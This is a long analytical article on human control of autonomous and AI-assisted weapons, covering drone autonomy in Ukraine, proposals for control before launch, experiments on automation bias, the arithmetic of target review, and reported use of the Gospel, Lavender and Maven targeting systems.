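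The Ukrainian restriction is therefore a policy setting, and software that can work without it may already exist. A developer with Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press, in *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, that both sides had the capability but did not use it widely. Ukraine has a practical reason for caution, because mistakes that kill civilians would mostly kill Ukrainians, as craigssmith observes in the newsletter post *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*. That reason is much stronger in a town than at a military site where the targets are fuel tanks.

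### Changing the software in flight

New software can also change how expensive aircraft behave, without new hardware. The YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet from the US company Anduril, is one of two types that the US Air Force ordered into production in June 2026 to fly alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force wants more than 150 of these aircraft by the end of the decade, at about $30 million each. It buys the autonomy software separately from the airframe, and a common architecture lets programs from different suppliers run on the same aircraft.

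Anduril's YFQ-44A has switched in mid-flight between Shield AI's Hivemind software and Anduril's own Lattice. Hindustan Times notes that the Air Force can therefore load new tactics as software updates. In October, an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A general tactical instructions, and its software carried them out.

The Air Force calls the aircraft semi-autonomous, and there is no report that it has fired a weapon without approval under either program. The switch shows that replaceable software controls how the aircraft flies and carries out orders. If the approval step is also in that software, a different program could omit it. A separate arming circuit that worked the same way under both programs would prevent this, but the Air Force has not said publicly whether there is one. Inspectors would face the same difficulty with small drones, since the best evidence of autonomy at Zaporizhzhia came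 from wreckage.

### The case for judgment before launch

Some writers think it's a mistake to focus on the last seconds of an attack. Wood (2026), an ethicist at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that people can keep meaningful control over a weapon they cannot contact after launch. He distinguishes the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, from the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. In his view, control requires people to be in the policy loop but not necessarily in the firing loop.

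His main example is an anti-tank weapon whose radar, microphones and ground-vibration sensors can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A competent commander would keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night, when farmers have gone home but tanks are still in the field. The commander could also require several sensors to agree before the weapon attacks, or load a list of markings it must never attack. Hardware also limits the damage, since a drone with one grenade can't bring down an apartment block and one with a range of five miles can't reach a distant city.

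Human Rights Watch has demanded that people control individual attacks and not only overall operations. Wood also objects that this would rule out automatic missile defences, which few people want to ban, and would cast doubt on anti-tank mines and long-range artillery. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building can't see everyone inside. If a civilian dies, the soldier may have acted wrongly, but still controlled the grenade.

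Deveraux (2026) takes a similar view in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, and proposes that the US Department of Defense certify the people who plan and launch such missions, specify which commanders may release each weapon, restrict the weapons to certain targets and situations, and investigate every unintended attack. Planners would use a checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas and how long a weapon may operate without human contact. Division headquarters might control the weapons that fly deep into enemy territory, while a brigade or battalion could release less controversial ones.

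These proposals are more specific than "appropriate levels of human judgment". But Deveraux also wants to redefine the loop to include a weapon's design and mission planning, so that no weapon could count as outside human control. Even a landmine would then have a human in the loop, and the public would learn nothing about a particular strike from hearing that a human was in the loop.

Michael Carey's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Lieber Institute, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal about maps. Carey argues that the requirement for a human to approve every lethal attack is "effectively dead" in Ukraine because it depends on a radio link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and the front often lacks all three. In Carey's view, an operator who approves machine-generated targets in seconds gives only nominal human approval to the machine's judgment.

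Under Carey's scheme, commanders would divide the battlefield into cells, rate the risk in each, and set how much autonomy a drone may use there and for how long. In an empty stretch of enemy territory, a certified drone could attack a defined type of target by itself. In a cell with a hospital, only a more reliable drone could do so, and others would need direct human control. A drone would switch to a cell's rules when it crossed the boundary on its stored map, without a radio message. When the time limit expired, it would switch to its most restrictive mode. Investigators could later check who had drawn each cell and whether its risk rating was justified.

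This gives the commander a real decision and time to think about it. But a drone that has lost its link can't get human approval in the hospital cell, so it would have to hold fire there. It also can't receive a new map if families flee into a cell that was empty at launch. Carey accepts that the hard part is keeping the ratings accurate as the battle moves. Carey also concedes that fibre-optic drones can preserve approval of each attack, which makes "effectively dead" too strong.

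### Not knowing what the weapon will hit

The main objection, which the International Committee of the Red Cross also raises, is that the user of a search weapon doesn't know what it will hit. How serious this is depends on what else is in the area. Suppose a drone's software mistakes one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a tank, and each mistake is independent. If the drone examines five civilian vehicles in a desert, the chance of at least one false match is about 0.5 percent. With 200 vehicles it is 18 percent, and with 2,000 it is 86 percent. A commander who chooses the desert therefore reduces the risk far more than most software improvements could, which supports Wood's argument. But the calculation depends on the commander's count of vehicles, which gets older throughout the flight.

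Flight time also weakens the comparison with artillery. A shell lands within a minute or two on a spot the crew chose, while a search drone may fly for much longer and can attack anywhere in its search area. Wood accepts that commanders need more extensive precautions as the time and distance between launch and impact grow. There might be no adequate precautions for a long search over a populated area.

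The Zaporizhzhia strike is a hard case for anyone who thinks limits set before launch are sufficient. By the Ukrainian account, the operators had limited the attack to one petrol station, one type of object and a single flight. Three civilians still died. Wood could reply that the operators had control and used it badly, because in his account control doesn't make an attack lawful or right. That reply is consistent, but it means control before launch protects civilians only if the people setting the limits want to protect them. Wood says his argument assumes that actors are in good faith. Approval of each attack also depends on good faith, but it gives someone a later chance to notice that something is wrong.

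Other critics doubt that software could ever make some of the necessary distinctions. Deveraux quotes two philosophers: Leonard Kahn, who holds that no algorithm can determine whether someone is a combatant, and Robert Sparrow, who argues that telling legitimate targets from illegitimate ones depends on context. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close combat among civilians.

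Ramos's experience doesn't clearly favour human judgment. In a long firefight in 2009, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position, and Ramos authorised the platoon to fire. It was the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped, as long as a person still decided.

The two sides disagree less about targets than about principle. Deveraux answers the critics partly by noting that the weapons need not attack people, and Sparrow has conceded that they could be ethical in roles where surrender is seldom an issue. Air-defence radars and tracked vehicles far from towns are the easiest cases for control before launch. Deveraux still opposes limiting the weapons to such targets, because that would make them less useful.

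Wood rules out weapons that go on learning after launch and does not endorse autonomous weapons in general, but he questions whether approving each target is safer. Setting a weapon's limits requires thinking through the whole attack in advance, whereas a person asked to approve a software recommendation may simply defer to it. In that case, he argues, the person approving the target may have less control than someone who launched a search drone.

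## Experiments on accepting a machine's recommendation

Wood's doubt about approving each target depends on a testable claim, that automation bias leads people to go along with what software recommends. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an early experiment on this bias in 1999. Their participants did a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it, missing events that the aid failed to point out (errors of omission). They also followed the aid's wrong instructions even when accurate instruments contradicted them (errors of commission).

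Mary Cummings studied software that helps operators redirect Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. In 2004 she reported signs of automation bias when the computer recommended a single course of action for hitting a new target.

A person reviewing a strike mainly risks errors of commission, because they receive a target nomination (a proposal to attack something or someone) and must accept or reject it. Recent experiments on how soldiers and cadets make such decisions have had more mixed results than the early work.

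### Israeli personnel who distrusted the software

The largest military experiment found the opposite of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, describes two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to its abstract, which Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real decision-support system used in targeting. Participants were averse to the system's advice, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). The aversion shrank when the researchers added features that explained the AI's output.

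The Carnegie Endowment (2026) published what appears to be an earlier account of the same research. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, and more detailed information closed the gap. The researchers found no automation bias in this setting but cautioned that it was a single study with clear limitations.

This is strong evidence that soldiers don't automatically prefer a machine's recommendation, because the sample was large, the participants were military personnel and the interface was realistic. But the comparison measures how willing people were to strike based on each source's recommendation. Someone can trust software less than an intelligence officer and still miss most of its errors. The effect of the explanations is also ambiguous, because explanations that make people readier to approve good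 recommendations may also make them readier to approve bad ones. Researchers can measure how well reviewers catch mistakes only if the experiment includes incorrect recommendations.

### Civilians and West Point cadets

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people respond to a machine's recommendation, using about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant practised on five pictures of aircraft, with feedback after each one. They then judged ten more aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and part of the aircraft was hidden. After most answers, they received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in testing. Participants could then change their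 answer. The researchers decided at random whether each recommendation was correct.

Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time. With AI advice, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and how much they had used it. Using a model, Horowitz and Kahn estimate the rate at 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. The researchers think that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little overrate it, and people who know a lot understand its limits.

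The curve is plausible, but changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. The top of the curve is also based on few people, because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The task was also very hard. The average participant identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would give 2.5, so participants had good reason to take advice.

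In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were also young and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which a participant could check the advice against the picture. Across all trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the researchers' model estimates rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

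Even the higher rates understate how much bad advice influenced participants, because those whose first answer was already wrong had no need to change it. Still, a cadet who accepts one wrong recommendation in twelve is far from approving them automatically.

The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, and they conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 45 percent figure is probably far too high. If 702 people each do five easier rounds and get AI advice in four of nine conditions, there would be about 1,560 trials with AI advice, close to the 1,592 in the analysis. The analysis therefore seems to include trials in which the AI merely confirmed a correct first answer, so a participant who sensibly kept that answer would count as averse.

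Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think West Point's training probably explains why the cadets did better, though they say they can't prove it. Cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft in practice, getting 77 percent right against the civilians' 52 percent, but they still did better when the model adjusted for practice scores. They took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians, and AI chatbots had become common in between. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the matched civilians made almost no distinction. This looks like good judgment, and it is what a commander would want as long as the description of the testing is true.

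### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. They told participants to imagine that they were directing armed drones and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight grey images for 650 milliseconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its own answer, participants answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed at random in half of the trials.

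| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Participants changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Participants went against their first identification in deciding whether to fire | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Almost everyone kept their answer when the robot agreed with it. When it disagreed, its appearance made little difference to how often people changed their answer. In the online experiment, they did so in 67.9 percent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1 percent of disagreements with a plain machine with a text box.

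The participants could not check the robot's accuracy, because the marked image was gone and nobody told them which answers had been right. If a person is right 72 percent of the time and the robot's errors are independent of theirs, the person should defer to the robot only if it is right more than 72 percent of the time. Online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, so changing their answers made sense given what they believed. Their mistake was to believe without evidence that the robot was more capable, even though it had told them at the start that it could be wrong.

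Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedures, that it wasn't particularly stressful, and that future studies should use people with relevant expertise. Their result is best read as showing what people do when they are unsure and can't look again. Some reviewers of real strikes are in the same position if they see only a blurred image and a label.

### Machine advice and human advice

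The robot experiments had no human adviser, so they can't show whether people deferred to the robot because it was a machine. Two other experiments compared human and machine advisers.

Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. One of the researchers works for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Each face came with guidance attributed to either an AI or people, and half of the guidance was wrong. On average, participants agreed with correct guidance 30.3 times out of 40 and with wrong guidance 17.3 times.

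The second number is less bad than it sounds, because people in earlier research were right about 67 percent of the time without guidance, so they would have been wrong about 13 times out of 40 anyway. The wrong guidance added roughly four errors and the correct guidance removed three or four, so overall accuracy was about the same as it would have been without guidance. Whether the guidance supposedly came from an AI or from humans made no significant difference.

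*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) tested people who knew their adviser well, 62 US military cadets who had worked for three months in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human assistant. The cadets chose, on a five-point scale, how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imaginary war. The assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed all the civilians. About half of the cadets changed their answer, 20 of the 41 with the robot and 10 of the 21 with the human. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again. About half of the 30 returned to their first answer.

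The dilemma had no correct answer, so none of these changes was an error. No group answered three times without advice, and some cadets may have changed their answer simply because they were asked again. But the cadets were no more likely to follow the robot's advice than the person's.

These experiments suggest that people defer to advice, but they give little support to the idea that people trust machines more than other people. Deference matters more for an approval step, because the reviewer has to catch a wrong nomination whether a person or a machine made it. Software adds a different danger, since it can repeat the same mistake in every nomination.

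### Why people accept a wrong recommendation

One reason people accept a machine's wrong recommendations is that they check too little. A review of earlier research by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, found that people made more automation errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. After a long run of correct answers, checking feels like a waste of time. Even trained specialists check too little, including fingerprint examiners, who use software that ranks possible matches from a database. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which researchers secretly shuffled the ranking, and examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top. According to Pearson and colleagues, examiners also declare more false matches near the top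 of such lists and miss more true ones further down.

Other people defer because they are unsure. In the laboratory version of the robot experiment, participants who changed their first answer had rated their confidence in it at 49 percent on average, compared with 66 percent for those who kept theirs. In the nine-country study, people who had failed every practice round changed more than 25 percent of their answers after AI advice, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect scores. If an unsure reviewer has already seen everything there is to see, telling them to look harder doesn't help. They need another source of information, or permission to leave the case undecided.

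People can also lose the ability to judge for themselves. The participants in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* sorted items with the help of a biased AI and then without it, and they kept making its errors. The errors persisted with practice and spread to ambiguous items, which suggests that people had learned the AI's rule rather than just being out of practice. The experiment was short, so it doesn't show what happens to an analyst over several years. Patriot crews may have lost skill gradually after the Army came to rely on the automatic mode, but the Army had also cut their training.

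Finally, rejecting a recommendation usually takes more work than accepting it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Half only had to mark the figures they thought were wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right ones. The second group missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was about the same, at 68 percent against 66.

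Making people do extra work to reject a recommendation therefore led them to accept more recommendations, both correct and incorrect. That may be harmless in a spreadsheet, but in targeting, wrongly approving a target has very different consequences from wrongly rejecting one. An officer who rejects a nomination may have to explain the decision or ask for more intelligence, while one who approves may only have to click. An armed force could reverse this imbalance by requiring the officer to write down what identifies the target before approving it. Beck and colleagues' results suggest that this would reduce both correct and incorrect approvals.

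### When people reject good advice

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 systematic review which found that people under-rely on AI more often than they over-rely on it, although this depends heavily on the context. One cause is that people quickly abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Beck and colleagues note that this happens even when the algorithm does better than people overall.

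Distrusting the software in an approval step can endanger people as well as protect them. Participants in the robot experiments seem to have seen rejecting a target as the safer error, since they were less willing to change a "civilian" answer to "enemy" than the reverse. The Israeli personnel were also most sceptical of the software when many civilians were at risk. If that caution carries over to real operations, it protects people. But software can also warn against a strike, for example by flagging that a building is a school, and an officer who has stopped trusting it may ignore the warning. Wrongly rejecting a nomination can also lead to deaths on the officer's own side, if the target was a rocket launcher about to fire.

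### What experience changes

The best evidence on how experience affects acceptance comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For moderately experienced readers, the figures were 81.3 and 24.8 percent. Very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions much better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

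Those effects are very large, and other medical experiments have found smaller ones. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching and trust in radiography*, readers of X-rays gained 13.4 percentage points in accuracy when the AI was right and lost 4.8 when it was wrong, while students lost 9.6 when it was wrong. If the figures for readers held in practice, the AI would raise average accuracy unless it was wrong in nearly three cases out of four. That is a good argument for using it in a clinic but a weaker one for using it in targeting, because average accuracy gives the same weight to missing an opportunity to strike as to killing a family.

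Knowing about AI is different from having experience with the task, and knowing only a little about AI may not help. If the curve that Horowitz and Kahn found is real, a short introductory course could take soldiers from being ignorant and wary of AI to being overconfident. Teaching them to recognise targets better would probably be safer, because people who were good at the task relied less on the advice.

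### The arithmetic of a review step

How much a review step achieves depends on three quantities. Let q be the share of nominations that are wrong, d the share of wrong nominations that reviewers catch, and f the share of right nominations that they reject by mistake. The share of approved nominations that are wrong is then

q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 − f)].

These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real system. Suppose software makes 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are wrong (q = 0.10), and reviewers reject 5 percent of the right ones (f = 0.05). They approve 855 of the 900 right nominations. The total number they approve also depends on how many of the wrong ones they catch.

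| Share of wrong nominations caught (d) | Wrong nominations approved | All nominations approved | Nominations rejected | Wrong share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95 | 950 | 50 | 10.0% |
| 0.2 | 80 | 935 | 65 | 8.6% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 905 | 95 | 5.5% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 865 | 135 | 1.2% |

In the first row, the reviewers reject 5 percent of correct and wrong nominations alike. This is no better than rejecting at random, so the share of wrong targets stays at 10 percent, even though a human approves every strike and the log contains 50 rejections. To find out whether the review worked, a commander would have to test it, for instance by slipping in nominations known to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers caught.

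The value of d also depends on the type of mistake. When Beck and colleagues planted errors in the greenhouse-gas figures, people caught 82 percent of the garbled numbers but only 31 percent of the errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for the data. If d takes these values and q and f stay the same, the share of approvals that are wrong is 2.1 percent for the first type of error and 7.5 percent for the second. A reviewer may usually notice that coordinates point to the wrong street but often miss that the software has counted the wrong sort of person as a fighter.

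Better software may not reduce wrong approvals, because reviewers may relax as it improves. For example, if engineers cut the error rate from 10 to 5 percent, but reviewers go from catching 90 percent of errors to catching 20 percent, the share of approvals that are wrong rises from 1.2 to 4.2 percent.

Adding a second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. Two independent reviewers who each catch half of the errors would catch three-quarters between them, lowering the share of wrong decisions from 5.5 percent with one reviewer to about 3 percent. But if both start from the same recommendation, they will tend to miss the same errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

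### Remedies that researchers have tested

A common proposal is to have people record their own judgment before they see the machine's. Participants in both the aircraft and the robot experiments did this, but most of those in the robot experiments still deferred to the robot when it disagreed, so recording a judgment first is not enough by itself. These experiments can't show how much it helps, because they had no group that saw the advice first. A log of first answers does let a commander see how often reviewers change their minds and whether they were right to.

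Forced delay has better support. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues on "cognitive forcing", which means designs that make people think before they get the AI's advice, such as a compulsory wait or advice that appears only on request. In a task about planning healthy meals, these designs reduced overreliance. But participants liked the most effective designs least, which suggests that crews under pressure would want to switch them off. They might be able to, because such a delay is usually a software setting.

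In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition Technology*, showing the AI's uncertainty increased pharmacists' trust in its recommendations. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) cites research in which people also trusted an AI more when they saw high accuracy figures. These increases are improvements only if people had trusted the AI too little before. A useful display would lower trust in doubtful cases and raise it in clear ones, and average trust can't show whether that happened.

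Warnings seem to do little to stop people from accepting wrong recommendations. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even when told that the system was unreliable, and experts were affected too. Beck and colleagues tested a financial incentive, offering half of their participants the chance of a bonus for being among the most accurate tenth. It had no clear effect, though the bonus was only 75 pence.

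Attitudes to AI made more difference in the same experiment. Sceptical participants missed fewer of the AI's errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Armed forces could choose reviewers with this in mind, but the experiment did not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results.

The West Point comparison is the most encouraging evidence for training, but the cadets differed from the civilians in many ways besides their courses. A direct test would be to train a random half of a class to look for the machine's errors, then give both halves the same nominations to review.

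### How far the results carry over to trained crews

The basic effect almost certainly carries over, because it appears in people who do such work for a living. Radiologists and fingerprint examiners are susceptible, and *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* mentions a randomised trial that found the same in physicians who use language models.

The size of the effect is much less certain. Laboratory participants often see advice that is wrong a third or half of the time, have nothing else to consult and know that nobody will die. A trained crew may have other sensors, colleagues to ask and a strong motive to be careful. But real errors may be rarer than laboratory ones, and rare errors make people less alert. Crews may also be reprimanded for delaying an attack, while participants are not. Crews also get tired. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue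 on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing in undersea threat detection*, participants relied on automatic cues to a reasonable degree, but the cues didn't improve their performance when they were alert. When they were tired, they became more confident in their false alarms.

The best guess is that trained crews behave like the cadets when they can check a recommendation against their own evidence, and more like the participants in the robot experiments when they can't. If so, how much information and time reviewers have matters more than whether they are soldiers.

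In all of these experiments, people judged a case they were given. Targeting software may also determine which cases a person sees. An article in War on the Rocks argues that this is a separate problem from automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. If the software has already filtered out the alternatives, a commander can examine each recommendation carefully and never learn that there was another choice.

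## Target approval under time and volume pressure

Targeting software affects both which cases a reviewer gets and how many. An armed force can make its approval step almost worthless by sending the reviewing officer more nominations than anyone could examine, even if the officer, the settings and the directive all stay the same.

### How long a reviewer has

The average time available for each decision is

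seconds per decision = reviewers × seconds each spends on duty / nominations.

One reviewer working for 24 hours without rest would have about 86 seconds for each of a thousand nominations. An armed force would probably have several reviewers working in shifts, as in the other rows of this table. All the rows are invented to illustrate the scale.

| Staffing for 1,000 nominations in a day | Average time per nomination |
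|---|---|
| One reviewer for 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| Five reviewers for eight hours each | 2.4 minutes |
| Twenty reviewers for eight hours each | 9.6 minutes |
| Twenty reviewers for eight hours each, with two checking every nomination | 4.8 minutes |

A low average review time isn't always a problem, because a reviewer who spends ten seconds on a radar station in the desert has more time for a building beside a hospital. But this only works if the reviewer can tell which cases are difficult before examining them. For example, if a database lists a school as a naval base, the school will look like an easy case.

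### Gospel and the supply of targets

In its 2014 and 2021 wars in Gaza, the Israeli air force attacked 100 to 200 targets a day and ran out of targets of military value, after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021, according to intelligence sources in *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation by +972 Magazine. In 2019 the army set up a target division built around AI, with hundreds of officers and soldiers. One of its programs, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), recommends buildings to attack, including the homes of suspected militants. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its AI produced 100 a day in 2021.

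After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, the Israeli army struck 15,000 targets in 35 days by its own count, or about 430 a day, compared with about 140 a day in 2021. A former intelligence officer said that a person looked at each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it. Someone who had worked in the target division said they followed a checklist, had no time to study a target, and felt "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate".

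Each target file also listed how many civilians an attack would probably kill. Under a general directive such as "Collateral Damage 5", staff could strike every target whose file listed five or fewer. A commander had therefore decided in advance how many civilian deaths were acceptable for a whole class of homes.

OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that the Israeli military credited the Gospel with finding enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. Critics called the system unproven at best. The number of strikes doesn't show which side is right. It also doesn't show how much of the increase was due to the software, because the army had also widened the range of things it would attack. Of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days, it classed 1,329 as "power targets", a category that included residential towers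 and public buildings.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

The Lavender software proposed people as targets instead of buildings. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an article for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting. By their account, the army trained the software on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people for the same characteristics and scored almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Examples of such characteristics in a book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

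People who scored above a threshold were listed as potential targets, and at its peak the list had 37,000 names. Other programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a man marked as a target entered his family's home.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred randomly chosen names by hand and found Lavender was correct for 90 percent of them. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. spent about 20 seconds on each name and handled dozens a day. The only check was that the target was male, since the army assumed the groups' military wings had no women. B. reported having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

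If this testimony is accurate, the check could catch only women whom the software had marked by mistake. B. said that most errors happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, all of whom would pass the check. The share of wrong nominations that reviewers caught (d in the earlier formula) must therefore have been close to zero for the most common kind of error.

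The sample of 300 names was a reasonable way to estimate the software's error rate, and its result of 90 percent accuracy would normally be correct to within three or four percentage points. But that result applied only to the threshold and the definition of a militant in use at the time, and B. said that both changed. On days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower scores. At times it used a broader definition, which brought in police officers and civil defence workers. A 10 percent error rate would mean 3,700 wrong names on a list of 37,000, and the rate was probably higher when the list was longest.

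The length of the list doesn't explain why the check was so short. One hundred analysts working ten hours a day could have spent ten minutes on each of the 37,000 names and finished in about six days. An hour per name would have taken them 37 days. The target division alone had hundreds of people, although they had other work. Another officer's explanation was that verifying a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time in a war. The army apparently accepted the errors because it thought the checking took too much time.

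Preset limits on civilian deaths saved more time. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. B. recalled that the limit fell to five after the first week. That made attacks difficult because whole families were often at home. The army then raised the limit again.

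B. also defended the software, trusting a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a serious argument, since grief and anger can distort judgment. It supports using the scores as evidence, but it doesn't explain why nobody had to look at the rest.

### The Israeli military's denial

The Guardian also reported on Lavender and gave the same figure of 37,000, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Used AI System ‘Lavender’ to Identify Palestinian Potential Targets*. It too relied on intelligence sources, so its report may not be independent confirmation. In a detailed reply, which The Guardian reproduced in *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) called some of the claims "baseless in fact" and said others reflected a misunderstanding of its directives and international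 law.

| Point in dispute | Officers quoted by Abraham | Statement by the IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | Software that scores how likely people are to be militants | A database that cross-references intelligence sources; the military uses no AI that predicts whether a person is a terrorist |
| What a listed name means | Officers treated it essentially as an order | It is not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack |
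| What the reviewer does | Checks for about 20 seconds that the target is male | Independently verifies that the target meets the legal definition and the military's own restrictions |
| Civilian deaths | Preset limits for each rank of militant | An individual assessment for every target |
| Attacks on homes | The first option, because homes were easier to find | No policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes |

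Much of the military's reply describes what its directives require, while the officers described what they did. Both accounts of the third row could be true, because a directive can require an independent examination that a unit under pressure cuts to 20 seconds. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

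The two accounts conflict on whether the software makes predictions. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a program that compared people with known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold", the officer said, adding that the army had used the program in May 2021 and that people made the final decisions. The lecture makes it hard to accept that the army had no such software, unless it had abandoned the program by 2023. The lecture doesn't show how carefully officers checked the results in the later war.

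The accounts also conflict on civilian deaths. The earlier +972 investigation supports the officers here because its sources also described preset limits, but the same two outlets published both investigations.

Later work has not settled the dispute. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, judged that the evidence pointed to speed more than accuracy, but added that outsiders can't fully verify the claims without access to the military's systems. In January 2025 Peter Layton argued, also for RUSI, that such software favours easier targets over harder ones and encourages the people who work with it to act. The Cove still described the main figures as disputed in 2026. It argued that an army using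 such software at scale needs a written procedure for human approval whether reviewers take 20 seconds or 200. Such an army does need one, but review time also matters a great deal for how many mistakes reviewers catch.

In the 2026 experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, participants distrusted targeting software. This is compatible with the officers' testimony, because participants could follow their own judgment, while officers who had to treat a list as an order could distrust it and still approve every name.

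### Maven and the first day of the war on Iran

The US armed forces use the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by the US company Palantir. It combines satellite images, surveillance data and other intelligence for planners and commanders. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, US forces used it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them, according to senior officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

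In exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, about 20 people using Maven software did work comparable to that of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. If a hundredth of the staff produces the same number of targets, each target gets a hundredth of the human time. This does little harm if the software has replaced people who only copied coordinates from one system to another, but it is dangerous if those people also noticed when something looked wrong.

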